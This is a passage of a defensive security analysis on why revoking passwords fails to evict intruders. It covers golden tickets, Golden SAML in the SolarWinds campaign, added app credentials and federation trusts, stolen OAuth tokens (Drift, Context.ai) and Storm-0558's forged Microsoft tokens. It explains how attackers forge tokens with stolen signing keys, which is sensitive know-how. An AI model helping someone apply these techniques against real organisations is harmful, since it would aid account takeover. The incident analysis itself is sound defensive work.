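There is no agreement on how often to reset the key when nothing seems wrong. The six agencies recommend every 12 months and MITRE suggests every 180 days, while AWS recommends every 90 days for its Samba-based directory. Microsoft argued in 2015 that regular resets shorten the useful life of a key that someone has stolen unnoticed. Shaikh and Garg, in a set of answers updated in 2024, give no fixed interval and are more doubtful about the benefit. They say that an attacker who once reached the domain controllers has probably built other ways back to them, and that periodic resets alone will not help against that. Both views can be right,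 because a routine reset stops a thief who has only the key, for example from an old backup, but does little against someone who still has a foothold.

### Revoking the right key

A defender could fairly object that revocation did not fail here. The company reset the employees' passwords, but the forged tickets depended on the krbtgt key, and they stopped working once the company properly revoked that key. On this view, defenders need to revoke the credential that the intruder's access depends on.

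The objection describes the mechanism correctly. As with other forged tokens, replacing the key invalidates every golden ticket, so the company doesn't need a list of them. The double reset may also expose the intruder. When someone presents a ticket made with the discarded key, the controller logs a decryption error, usually with the network address that sent the ticket. Soria-Machado and colleagues warn that the log entry doesn't name the user and can be a false alarm, but they expect such errors to be rare enough to investigate.

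Anyone who makes this objection also accepts that the initial credential was the wrong credential to revoke, and a company often has no direct way to know which one is right. If the intruder took the key from a backup, the domain controllers have no record of the theft. The company can deal with that uncertainty by resetting krbtgt on suspicion, which is a tolerable burden. A reset is less effective against an intruder who copied the whole database, because the company then has to replace every password in the domain while keeping the intruder away from the controllers that store the new ones. The same difficulty arises when a company's own server signs its employees in to cloud services, because a stolen signing key lets the intruder forge access outside the Windows domain as well.

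## Golden SAML and the SolarWinds intrusion

A company that uses its own server to sign its staff in to Microsoft 365 keeps the signing key on its premises. An intruder who copies the key can enter the company's cloud mail as any employee, from any computer, without going through the company's network again. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, did this to some of its victims in 2020, in a campaign best known for altered updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network-monitoring product.

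### How a company's server vouches for an employee

An assertion, the signed statement that AD FS issues about an employee, consists of claims. *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against APT29*, a guide by the security company Mandiant, which investigated the SolarWinds campaign, explains that a claim can be any fact about the employee, such as a group she belongs to or whether she passed a second check when signing in.

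The public key that matches the AD FS signing key is in a file called a certificate, and Entra ID stores a copy of the certificate. Administrators often use "token-signing certificate" for both the certificate and the signing key, so advice to rotate the certificate means replacing both.

Besides the signature and the expiry time, Microsoft 365 checks that the assertion is properly built and comes from the expected issuer. It also checks that an identifier in the assertion, the ImmutableID, belongs to a user in Entra ID. Finally, it applies any conditional access policies, which are the company's rules about who may sign in and under what conditions.

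A forger with the signing key can satisfy most of these checks by filling in the right values. These include the ImmutableID, which anyone with an account in the company's directory can look up for every other user. Mandiant points out that an intruder who copies the key and the full list of identifiers once can issue assertions for any user in the organisation.

The damage can spread beyond mail. In a blog article on these attacks, Microsoft describes a common arrangement in which cloud applications trust Entra ID and Entra ID trusts the company's AD FS server. If the company's payroll application works this way, an intruder can present a forged assertion to Entra ID, which accepts it and issues a real token for the application. The payroll application receives only the real token, so it has no forgery to detect, and the intruder doesn't need Entra ID's own key.

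### CyberArk's comparison with golden tickets

Writing for the security company CyberArk, Reiner first described the technique in *Golden SAML* (2017) and named it after golden tickets. The security writer Roger Grimes had defined a golden ticket attack as one in which the intruder is really forging the issuer, and Reiner applies that definition to both attacks.

| | Golden ticket | Golden SAML |
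|---|---|---|
| Key the intruder copies | The krbtgt key | The AD FS signing key |
| What the intruder forges | A ticket-granting ticket | A SAML assertion |
| What accepts the forgery | The domain's own controllers | Any service that trusts the AD FS server |
| Where the intruder can use it | Where they can reach a domain controller | Often anywhere on the internet |

Golden SAML also requires less access. Reiner writes that the intruder needs only the account that runs AD FS, not an administrator's control of the domain.

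Reiner lists four advantages for the intruder: they can make the forgery almost anywhere, it works even where users need a second factor, changing a user's password does not affect it, and the signing key "is not renewed automatically". The last claim is too strong, because according to Mandiant, AD FS by default creates a certificate valid for one year and replaces it automatically. But administrators can turn this off, and even where it works, a year is a long time to leave a stolen key in use.

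A forged assertion can be shorter-lived than a golden ticket. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, refuses any assertion issued more than five minutes earlier, whatever validity period the forger writes into it. An intruder therefore can't save one for later use the way the CERT-EU team saved its six-year-old ticket. But the time limit gives little protection against someone who has the key, because they can make a new assertion whenever they want to sign in.

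Reiner did not consider the technique a vulnerability in SAML or in any product, because the intruder must already control an important part of the network. This is true, but it does not explain how the company can remove an intruder who has used that control to copy the key.

### Why the second factor does not help

In the arrangement Mandiant describes, AD FS asks the employee for her password and a second proof, such as a code from her phone. After she provides both, AD FS includes in the assertion a claim that she passed multi-factor authentication. Microsoft 365 relies on that claim and never handles the code. A forger can add the same claim without contacting her phone.

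As with a golden ticket, resetting the impersonated user's password has no effect, and if the company disables that account, the intruder can forge a token for a colleague instead. The intruder can do this on a computer with no connection to the company, so it no longer matters how they first got in.

In a more recent Mandiant report, *The ‘Ghost’ in the Database*, Mathew (2026) writes that the technique bypasses multi-factor authentication, conditional access "and all identity-based controls". That is probably too sweeping for a company that has limited what Entra ID accepts from its AD FS server. Microsoft recommends having Entra ID check the second factor itself, so that a forged assertion only gets the intruder as far as a prompt they can't answer. It also advises companies to restrict which users the server can authenticate and which claims Entra ID will accept from it. If cloud administrators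 are not among those users, the stolen key cannot directly give the intruder an administrator's powers. In the earlier model, these settings make M(H) smaller, though the intruder can still read the mail of any user the server can authenticate unless Entra ID requires its own second factor.

### The campaign, from January 2019 to April 2021

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor and manage their networks. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report from the US Congress's audit office, gives the main dates. The intruders were in SolarWinds' own network by January 2019, according to the company's chief executive. They first put test code into Orion, then in February 2020 added malicious code to a file that SolarWinds, unaware of the change, included in several updates. Customers could download these from late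 March to early June.

After a customer installed a compromised SolarWinds update, the malicious code did nothing for about two weeks, which helped it avoid detection. It then collected information about the customer's systems, and some of those systems connected to the intruders' servers. The intruders used this information to decide which customers to pursue.

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an altered update, but that the intruders compromised fewer than 100 of them, well under 1%. In *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the company complains that news reports treated the larger number as a count of hacked customers. A White House official put the number compromised slightly higher than SolarWinds did, at about 100 private-sector organisations and nine federal agencies, a tally that CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack* repeats.

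In "some, but not all" of the intrusions Mandiant could observe, the SVR's hackers, whom it calls APT29, moved from the victim's internal network to its Microsoft 365 accounts. The hackers obtained administrators' credentials, used them to reach the AD FS server and took its signing key. They could then read mail in the cloud without using the altered Orion software. Mandiant notes that there is no formal security boundary between a company's own network and Microsoft 365, so investigators who find such an intruder in one often need to search the other.

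FireEye, the security firm that then owned Mandiant, uncovered the campaign when it realised someone had broken into its own systems. GAO dates the first evidence to November 2020. FireEye told SolarWinds about the altered updates on 11 December, and two days later CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies on the Orion compromise. The Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response* records that the US government formally attributed the attack to the SVR on 15 April 2021 and imposed sanctions.

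### How many victims faced forged assertions

In written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (*Questions for the Record*, 2021), Microsoft president Brad Smith said the intruders had used Golden SAML to get into Office 365 accounts in "only 15 percent" of the attacks Microsoft saw. In the other 85%, they compromised identities in other ways.

Smith did not give a total, so the percentage doesn't yield an exact number of victims. If Microsoft saw about 100 attacks, it would mean roughly 15. The figure could be too low, because a sign-in with a forged assertion looks much like a real one, and Microsoft had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. But Microsoft runs the service that accepted the forgeries, so few others were better placed to count them.

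Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, an article on the final version of the NIST guide, gives a much larger number, saying that the attackers forged assertions at "thousands of organizations". This is very hard to reconcile with about 100 compromised organisations and nine agencies, let alone with Smith's 15%. The larger figure may come from confusing the customers who received the altered software with those the intruders went on to attack.

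Smith used his figure to defend Microsoft's priorities. Senator Ron Wyden had asked why the company did not warn customers about Golden SAML after 2017, and quoted a Microsoft employee who in 2015 had called the token-signing certificate "the bedrock of security" for AD FS. Smith replied that nobody had seen the technique in a real attack before this campaign. He also argued that it works only after an intruder has taken over much of the network and has many other methods available, so customers were better off focusing on keeping intruders out.

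This is reasonable advice about prevention, but it is less helpful to a company that already has an intruder. If the company removes everything except the stolen signing key, the intruder can still get back in, no matter how rarely intruders steal such keys. Smith's other 85% matters just as much for eviction, because replacing the signing key would not have removed the credentials and trust settings that the same intruders added elsewhere.

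### What removing Orion left behind

A hypothetical company installs an altered Orion update in April 2020. The intruders become active in May, reach the AD FS server in June and copy its signing key. In mid-December the company learns of the compromise from the news and removes Orion the same day. The intruders can no longer send commands through the malicious code in the update.

In January, an intruder working from another country writes an assertion that names the finance director, signs it with the copied key and presents it to Microsoft 365. The signature matches the public key stored in Entra ID, so the service opens her mailbox. If AD FS created that key in March 2020 and replaces it on the default yearly schedule, the intruder can keep doing this until about March 2021, or longer if the company has turned off automatic replacement.

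Mandiant therefore treats removing the SolarWinds software as part of one step in a ten-step plan. Rotating the signing key is a separate step, which comes after the company has regained control of its internal network. As with krbtgt, an intruder who can still reach the server could copy the new key.

The US Justice Department's case shows that intruders could keep their access to cloud mail after the Orion compromise became public. On 24 December 2020, eleven days after CISA's directive, the department learned that someone had been accessing its Microsoft 365 mail, which it linked to the SolarWinds incident. It first estimated that around 3% of its mailboxes were involved. It later disclosed that the intruders had probably had access from about 7 May to 27 December and had compromised accounts in 27 US Attorneys' offices. The department said they accessed the accounts of at least 80% of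 employees in the offices of the four New York districts.

This case is weaker evidence about Golden SAML in particular. The department said it had eliminated "the identified method" of access but didn't say what the method was, so the intruders may not have forged anything. It also didn't say when it removed or disconnected Orion. Its statements do show that two weeks of public alarm about Orion did not by themselves end the intruders' access to the mail.

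Investigators also could not be sure afterwards that they had found all of the intruders' access. GAO reported in January 2022 that CISA's work with the affected agencies had given "a degree of confidence" that the intruders were gone, but warned that they might still have undiscovered access to agency and company networks.

### Rotating the token-signing certificate

The double rotation that MITRE advises for AD FS is necessary because Entra ID keeps information about both the current and previous certificates, as Microsoft's *Emergency rotation of the AD FS certificates* explains. The first rotation makes the stolen key the previous one, which Entra ID may still accept. Creating a second replacement and passing it to Entra ID too removes the stolen key.

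The company can make the second replacement immediately, without the ten-hour wait that resetting krbtgt requires, because an employee who has already signed in to Microsoft 365 is using tokens that Microsoft issued, and her session does not depend on K0. Mandiant and CISA both advise companies to revoke everyone's refresh tokens right afterwards.

The administrator also has to delete the old certificate from AD FS, because it could otherwise remain usable. CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates* (2025) then has administrators check that Entra ID no longer holds the old certificate, which they can recognise by its thumbprint, a short string computed from the certificate's contents. Microsoft says a company responding to a theft should also replace the separate certificates that protect web connections to its AD FS servers.

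Replacing the signing key is harder when several services rely on it. A company might use AD FS to sign its staff in to Microsoft 365, AWS and a supplier's ordering system, each of which has its own copy of the public key. Some services can fetch the new key automatically from the federation metadata, a file in which AD FS publishes its current certificates. For the rest, the company has to send the new public key to the service's operator, who has to install it. The company would normally give operators notice, but an emergency rotation skips that step, and Microsoft warns that sign-ins may fail until every partner has the new key.

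Until the ordering system's operator replaces K0 with K1, the system rejects the company's real employees, whose assertions are now signed with K1, and accepts the intruder, who still signs with K0. The employees will soon complain, and the operator will install K1. But if the operator doesn't also delete K0, the complaints will stop and the intruder can still get in. A company therefore has to ask each partner whether it has removed the old key, because a working sign-in shows only that the partner has added the new one.

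Other services can also issue credentials that outlast the rotation. In Reiner's demonstration, AWS accepted a forged assertion and returned temporary AWS credentials, which a company would have to revoke at AWS or leave to expire.

### The position in 2026

Golden SAML still works, although Microsoft seldom sees it. At the time of its blog article, Microsoft's response teams had reported 20 such attacks in 24 months, on fewer than ten customers, while it was blocking more than 7,000 password attacks every second. Separate automatic detections pointed to around 50 affected users a month worldwide. These figures cover only what Microsoft noticed. In July 2026, Mathew still ranked the technique among the most effective ways to forge identities in Microsoft's systems.

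That same month, Microsoft disclosed a flaw that had weakened the protection of AD FS signing keys. AD FS encrypts its signing key and keeps the secret needed to decrypt it in a restricted part of Active Directory. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-56155* (2026) reports that the permissions on that part of the directory were insecure and that attackers had already exploited the flaw. Microsoft's July update could detect the insecure permissions, and since 13 October 2026 its updates have corrected them automatically unless an administrator opts out. Correcting the permissions makes later theft harder but does not invalidate a key that someone has already copied, so a company that suspects a theft still needs to rotate its signing key.

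According to Infosecurity Magazine, the final NIST guide, which is voluntary, now calls for signing keys to be replaced routinely, at least every 90 days on high-impact systems and within a year on all others. The default AD FS certificate lasts a year, so it would meet only the second limit.

Mathew's main finding is that a manual rotation can go wrong without anyone noticing. Mandiant was running a red-team exercise, in which a client pays security staff to attack its network as an intruder would. The client had turned off automatic certificate replacement and installed a new certificate by hand. AD FS was signing with the new key, but its configuration database still listed the old, expired certificate.

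The testers first recovered the key listed in the database. Entra ID rejected the assertions they forged with it, so the client's rotation would have locked a thief with only the old key out of Entra ID. But the testers had full control of the AD FS server, which also held the key it was using. They obtained that key and forged an assertion in the name of a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra ID, and Entra ID accepted it. Mathew concludes that a company should treat the signing key as stolen whenever an intruder has had this level of control over an AD FS server.

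A defender who looks only at the database could be misled about which key is in use, and might revoke the wrong one or believe that a replacement had not happened. Mathew therefore recommends that, after every rotation, defenders compare the AD FS configuration, the certificates installed on the server, and the federation metadata that other services read. An administrator who installs a new certificate by hand must also configure AD FS to use it and then check which certificate AD FS reports. If warning Event ID 385 appears in the server's log afterwards, the records may still not match. Mathew describes the client's configuration as common in large organisations, but doesn't say how many have ended up with mismatched records.

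## Added credentials and altered trust relationships

An intruder with administrator rights may not need to steal a signing key, because they can add credentials and trust relationships through the company's own settings. Mandiant lists eight techniques it has seen APT29 and other hackers use against Microsoft 365, and only one, Golden SAML, depends on copying the key.

### A second secret for an application

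Suppose a company has a backup program that copies everyone's mail each night. The program has its own identity in Entra ID, with permission to read every mailbox. It signs in with a certificate or a secret (in effect, a long password). No person takes part in the sign-in, so there is no second factor.

Entra ID doesn't display existing secrets, so an intruder can't copy one from there. But an application can have several secrets, and an administrator with the right role can add more. Mandiant saw APT29 search victims' applications for ones that could already read mail or files, then add a secret or certificate to them. This required an account that could manage applications, and the hackers often targeted people with the Application Administrator role.

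The audit log records who added the credential and to which application. But a routine renewal leaves the same kind of entry, and the application's permissions look the same as before. If the intruder adds the credential through Microsoft's administration website, the log shows a Microsoft network address instead of the intruder's. When they later sign in as the backup program, the log shows where they connected from but not which of the program's secrets they used.

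Resetting passwords has no effect on a secret that an intruder has added to an application, even if the company resets the password of the administrator whose account the intruder used. The company has to delete the secret, and Mandiant advises revoking all refresh tokens straight afterwards. If the intruder adds a secret to the original copy of an application that other organisations use, they can read those organisations' data too.

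### Midnight Blizzard

In late November 2023, the hackers Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and Mandiant calls APT29 began guessing passwords for accounts in an old Microsoft test tenant (a tenant is one organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud). Microsoft (2024) detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and reported that the hackers had read a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts.

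In a fuller report later that month, Microsoft (2024) explained how hackers used a test account without multifactor authentication to reach corporate mail. From that account, they took over an old test application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate environment. They created several more applications and a new user account to approve them in that environment. They then used the old application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes.

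If Microsoft had reset the test account's password at that point, the hackers would still have had the old application, the new applications and the new user. Microsoft notes that intruders use applications to keep their access after losing the account they started with.

### An issuer of the intruder's own

A company registers its internet domain names, such as the one after the @ in its email addresses, in Entra ID. (These are unrelated to the Windows domains that krbtgt protects.) An administrator can mark a domain as federated, and Entra ID then accepts assertions from an issuer named in the domain's settings.

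An intruder with the Global Administrator role can register a new domain and name their own server as its issuer. An assertion from one federated domain can name a user from any other domain in the same tenant, so the intruder can use a server registered for a subsidiary's staff to sign in as the finance director. Resetting her password or replacing the AD FS signing key does not disable this trust or any other the intruder has added.

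Mandiant saw this in an investigation of suspected APT29 activity. Ordinary criminals do it too. According to Microsoft (2025), the ransomware group Storm-0501 added federated domains that let it sign in as nearly any user.

The intruder can also add a second certificate to the settings of a domain the company already uses, which leaves the list of domains unchanged. This requires either the Global Administrator role or the narrower Hybrid Identity Administrator role. The log records who changed the settings and from what address, but not what they changed. The change could be a planned certificate renewal, so an investigator has to inspect the certificates.

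An assertion has to contain the ImmutableID of the user it names, so nobody can forge one for an account that has no ImmutableID. Administrator accounts that exist only in the cloud don't need an ImmutableID. To limit the harm, Mandiant advises companies to delete and recreate any such account that has one.

### A newly enrolled device

In another Storm-0501 attack, the group found an account with global administrator rights whose owner had never registered a second factor. According to Microsoft, quoted in SecurityWeek, the hackers reset the account's password, signed in, and registered their own second factor when Entra ID prompted them to add one.

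An intruder signed in as a user can often enrol a new device on her account, just as she would after buying a new phone. The device appears among the account's sign-in methods, where it may look like any other phone. A password reset leaves it in place.

CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* tells responders to check every enrolled device and remove any that nobody can account for. It also tells them to replace the secrets that remote-access systems use to generate sign-in codes. An intruder who has copied those secrets may be able to produce valid codes without enrolling anything.

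### Consent to an outside application

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application access to her data through tokens, without sharing her password. In September 2026, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center warned in *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* that hackers were abusing OAuth to target prominent people and their families. The hackers pose as officials or journalists and send a link to a supposed shared file. The link opens a genuine sign-in page from a provider such as Google or Microsoft. When the victim signs in and approves the request, the hackers' application gains access to her mail.

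IC3 says that changing the password does not end this access and the victim has to remove the application in her security settings. That may be slightly too broad for Entra ID, which revokes some refresh tokens after a password change. According to SC Media's *OAuth token abuse*, the tokens most likely to survive are those held by "confidential" applications, which can keep a secret of their own, usually because they run on a server. An intruder can easily build such an application, so it is safer to assume that the access continues.

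An ordinary employee can approve an application's access to her own mailbox if company policy allows it, but only an administrator can approve access to everyone's. The company's log records the consent and the permissions but not the creation of the application, because the intruder registered it in their own tenant. To an administrator, the result looks much like an employee connecting a new calendar tool.

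Sometimes the application is legitimate and the intruder steals tokens from the company that runs it. Drift is an AI chatbot for corporate websites, owned by Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales records. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

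Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used the tokens to copy customers' Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Resetting every employee's password on 9 August would not have stopped the theft from a customer, because the tokens belonged to Drift.

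Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. But Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft asked customers that day to reconnect Drift and didn't tell them that anyone had stolen tokens. A customer could have taken this for maintenance and looked no further. That would have been a serious mistake, because the intruder was searching the copied data for other credentials, including passwords and Amazon cloud keys, which revoking Drift's tokens did not disable.

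The first round of revocation also missed some tokens. On 28 August Google found that the intruder had taken tokens for Drift's email connection, and revoked them. Salesloft later replaced the keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. Customers who had connected Drift with their own keys still had to revoke those keys in each connected product.

In March 2026, an intruder broke into Context.ai, which makes AI tools, and the company shut down the affected cloud systems. According to its *Security Update*, it learned in April that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web-hosting company. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Shutting down Context.ai's servers would not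 by itself have cancelled that token, because Google's system was the one that accepted it.

Vercel (2026) says the intruder took over the employee's Google account, then their Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems and read some customers' stored secrets. Vercel warned those customers that deleting their projects or even their accounts was not enough, because the secrets might still give access to other systems. It closed the incident on 16 October, about six months after announcing it.

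### Rights inherited from a service provider

Many companies pay a Microsoft reseller or other provider to run their cloud systems. Under a common arrangement, some of the provider's staff can act as Global Administrators in the customer's tenant while signing in with accounts in the provider's own tenant. Mandiant saw APT29 break into such providers and use their accounts to reach customers.

An intruder using a provider's access doesn't have to create anything in the customer's environment, since the customer agreed to that access long before. The customer can filter its sign-in log for the provider's visits, but the intruder's activity can look like normal work because the provider's staff are supposed to sign in and change settings. Resetting every user's password in the customer's directory wouldn't affect the provider's accounts, because they are in the provider's own directory.

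Administrator roles held by a provider's accounts are easy to overlook because, as Mandiant notes, the usual list of administrator roles in Entra ID doesn't show them. An administrator has to open a separate page on partner relationships to see the provider's roles, and can remove them there.

### Why a trust is harder to revoke than a key

A company can replace a stolen key without knowing what the intruder did with it, but it can't remove a trust relationship the intruder added until someone notices it and decides that it doesn't belong.

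An administrator reviewing her company's four federated domains after a break-in may recognise only the main one and one that came with a business bought in 2019. The other two have plausible names, and the colleague who set up most of the domains has left. She could lock out a subsidiary by deleting a legitimate domain, but the intruder can still sign in as almost anyone if she keeps the wrong one. A list dated before the break-in would show her which domain was new.

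In its eviction guidance, CISA asks responders to check whether each application's rights and credentials are "as intended and still necessary", and to include trusts shared with outside providers. Responders can only do this if somebody knows what the company intended. CISA also wants agencies to record the expected state of their privileged accounts as a baseline and to monitor changes to it automatically.

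The company needs to record its baseline before the intrusion, because one first written during it would include the intruder's additions as normal. Even a week-old baseline may have this problem, since CISA warned that in many of the SolarWinds cases the intruders might have had access for months. The company also needs to keep the baseline somewhere the intruder can't edit it.

A company without a baseline can still delete all of an application's secrets and issue a new one, which removes the intruder's secret without anyone having to identify it. A similar step for federation is more disruptive. CISA passes on Microsoft's recommendation to remove the federation trusts between a company's own network and the cloud altogether, after which staff need another way to sign in.

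A baseline would have helped much less with Drift, because customers had approved the connection and it would have been on any list of legitimate applications. The same is true of a service provider's access. Comparing lists reveals what an intruder has added, but to catch misuse of approved access, a company has to monitor what the application or provider does.

### How far the logs help

Most of these changes leave a log entry, so a company can sometimes find and undo them by reading the log. Mandiant says most organisations add federated domains or application credentials so rarely that they could have an alert for every addition. Once someone has found an unwanted domain or credential, deleting it is simple.

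However, the changes can go unnoticed for a long time, even at companies with plenty of expertise. Midnight Blizzard was in Microsoft's systems for about six or seven weeks. Microsoft says it identified the attack by reviewing mailbox activity in its logs, which suggests that it did not discover the hackers through the new applications or the new user. At Salesloft, the intruder's activity began on 22 March, and the company brought in Mandiant in late August. By then, the guest user, added by June at the latest, had probably been there for at least two months.

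By then the relevant log entries may be gone. Mandiant recommends keeping mailbox audit logs for at least 90 days. If a company kept all its logs for exactly 90 days and, like the Justice Department, discovered on 24 December an intrusion that began in May, its logs would go back only to 25 September. A federated domain added in June would still be in the settings, but the company would have no record of who added it or when. In the Midnight Blizzard case, 90 days of logs would have covered the whole intrusion.

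Logs also cover some changes badly. Exchange has a role that lets one account act as the owner of any mailbox. The log records when someone grants that role, but it lists everything done with it under the mailbox owner's name. In other cases, Mandiant saw hackers open an inbox to the "Default" user, which means everyone with an account in the organisation. They then signed in every day as a low-ranking employee to collect the mail, so resetting the mailbox owner's password would not have stopped them.

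Hackers have also turned off the detailed audit feature for the people they were spying on, which immediately stops it from recording which messages are opened. One log entry for this change doesn't show what was changed, and another includes the details in a format that software can't always read.

Finally, defenders have to look for added access before they can remove it. The Hacker News' *The Back Door Attackers Know About* (2026) reports a survey by the security vendor Material Security in which 80% of security leaders called unmanaged OAuth grants a critical or significant risk. Yet 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor them at scale, and another 33% relied on manual methods such as spreadsheets. The exact figures deserve some caution because a vendor has an interest in finding such a gap.

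## Storm-0558: a stolen signing key at the cloud provider

In 2023, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens and read several organisations' mail. A company can replace its own AD FS signing key if it is stolen, but these organisations had no control over Microsoft's key. Only Microsoft could end the access, and it shut the group out of the victims' mail within about a week of working out which key to refuse.

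The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts connected with them. Its targets included the US Commerce Secretary, the US ambassador to China and a member of Congress. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

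Microsoft dates the access from 15 May, but the Board heard that the standard 30-day limit on logs might have hidden earlier activity. Microsoft first heard of the intrusion on 16 June, when 30-day logs would have gone back only to 17 May.

Microsoft named the group Storm-0558, renamed it Antique Typhoon in August 2024, and judged that it was spying from China. Google linked at least part of the group to the 2011 intrusion at the security company RSA, in which thieves took the secret keys used to generate sign-in codes for tens of millions of people. The group therefore seems to have long been interested in the secrets that companies use to issue credentials.

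### A key past its retirement date

Microsoft runs one sign-in system for consumer services such as Outlook.com and another, Entra ID, for organisations. Each has its own signing keys. The stolen key belonged to the consumer system. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but delayed doing so because of difficulties in hardening the system.

Entra ID's keys rotated automatically, but staff replaced the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys. It had no alert to warn staff that a key was old. The Board concludes that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept up the rotation. The pause is understandable, because an old key causes no visible trouble until someone steals it, while a botched rotation locks out legitimate users immediately.

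Microsoft describes the key as inactive, meaning its own systems no longer signed with it, but verifiers still accepted it. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, traced the matching certificate through archived copies of Microsoft's published key list. The certificate expired on 4 April 2021, yet the public key was still on the list on 27 June 2023.

### Why a consumer key opened government mail

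A consumer key should have opened only consumer mail, and Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how this one also opened government mail. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing a combined list of public keys for applications that serve both consumers and organisations. After a verifier matches a signature to a key on this list, it must also confirm that the key is allowed to sign for the issuer named in the token.

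Suppose a token gives the State Department's part of Entra ID as its issuer but is signed with the consumer key. The signature is valid and the key is on the list, so a verifier that checks nothing else will accept the token.

Microsoft documented the extra check but did not build it into the code library that developers used for checking signatures. When its mail systems switched to the combined list in 2022, the mail developers assumed that the library performed all the necessary checks and added none of their own. From then on, enterprise mail accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

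Neither fault alone would have let the group read the State Department's mail. The key by itself would have opened only personal accounts, and the validation error could not be exploited without a key. The missed retirement looks worse because enterprise mail began to accept consumer keys only in 2022, when the 2016 key should already have been retired.

### Exchanging one token for another

A third flaw let the group turn a forged token into a supply of real ones. As Microsoft describes it, the sequence went roughly like this:

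1. The intruders forged a token in an employee's name and presented it to Outlook on the web, the browser version of the mail service.
2. Outlook accepted it and treated them as that employee.
3. They asked a function inside Outlook for an access token to Exchange Online, the service that holds organisations' mail. The function issued a real one.
4. They used the real token to download mail. When they wanted another, they presented the one they had to the same function, which issued a new one.

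The design flaw was in step 4. The function should have accepted only tokens from one of Microsoft's two sign-in systems, but it also accepted tokens it had issued itself.

After step 3, the intruders no longer needed the stolen key for that mailbox. If Microsoft had stopped accepting the key and done nothing else, the intruders might have kept renewing the real tokens they already held. In the earlier model, a real token is an item in H that can be used to get its own replacement.

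### Ten days on the wrong theory

The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid for a premium Microsoft licence, which included a log of mailbox access. Its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that flagged unusual activity in the log. The rule had raised false alarms before, but when it raised several alerts on 16 June, the department investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

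CISA later imitated the group's method of downloading mail, though it could not forge the token without the key. It concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in this log. But few if any of the other victims had bought the licence needed to get the log, and the Board heard that few organisations with access to it studied it in detail.

The intruders had not taken tokens from anyone's device, but Microsoft at first reasonably assumed that they were stealing real tokens, most probably with malware on users' devices. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected Apple mobile devices in particular, and spent the first two days of its investigation gathering as many of the victims' devices as it could, without result. The US Commerce Department, which Microsoft alerted on 23 June, also collected its affected users' devices.

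Meanwhile, the group kept reading mail. By 19 June the State Department had identified six affected accounts, including those of staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. The group entered six more between 21 and 24 June. Investigators later found a thirteenth by examining a rented server the group had used. As with other forgeries, resetting passwords would not have kept the group out.

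Microsoft's analysts compared the verifier's records with the issuer's, as MITRE suggests for forged tokens, and saw that the group's access to Exchange did not match any token in Entra ID's logs. This led them to suspect a stolen enterprise key, but on 26 June they found that the group had signed the tokens with a consumer key. This took ten days, even though Microsoft ran both the issuer and the verifier and could read the logs of both.

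Customers had far less evidence to work from. Microsoft turned on better logging for identified victims, but could not give them past entries it had never collected. It first told the Commerce Department that the group had accessed the department's data on 21 June, but additional logs later showed access as early as 6 June.

Some victims also received advice suited to a stolen password rather than a stolen signing key. The first message Congressman Don Bacon noticed from Microsoft prompted him to change his password. The message looked odd to him, so he changed the password directly instead of following the link. According to the Board, the FBI later told him that he had done nothing wrong and that the intrusion had come through Microsoft.

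### Closing the access

Microsoft lists four dated steps. The last column of the table shows what the group could still have done after each one, inferred from the descriptions.

| Date in 2023 | Microsoft's step | What the group could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Outlook on the web stopped renewing tokens that its own function had issued | Forge a new token for any mailbox |
| 27 June | Outlook on the web refused tokens signed with the stolen key, which closed enterprise mail | Read some consumer mail |
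| 29 June | Microsoft finished replacing the key and revoked all the consumer keys then valid | Use tokens already made for consumer accounts |
| 3 July | Microsoft blocked the key for all affected consumer customers | Nothing with this key |

By 27 June, Microsoft had also cleared related data that its other systems had cached (stored for quick reuse). The Board says this was to invalidate every credential derived from the stolen key. This was necessary because a system with a stored record of accepting a token may not check the signature again.

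The Board's timeline gives an earlier date for the main fix, with Microsoft invalidating the key on 24 June. It cites an anonymous source and Microsoft's own analysis, but the date does not appear in that analysis. Elsewhere in the report, the Board writes that Microsoft discovered the misuse of the key on 26 June, so Microsoft could hardly have invalidated the key in response two days earlier.

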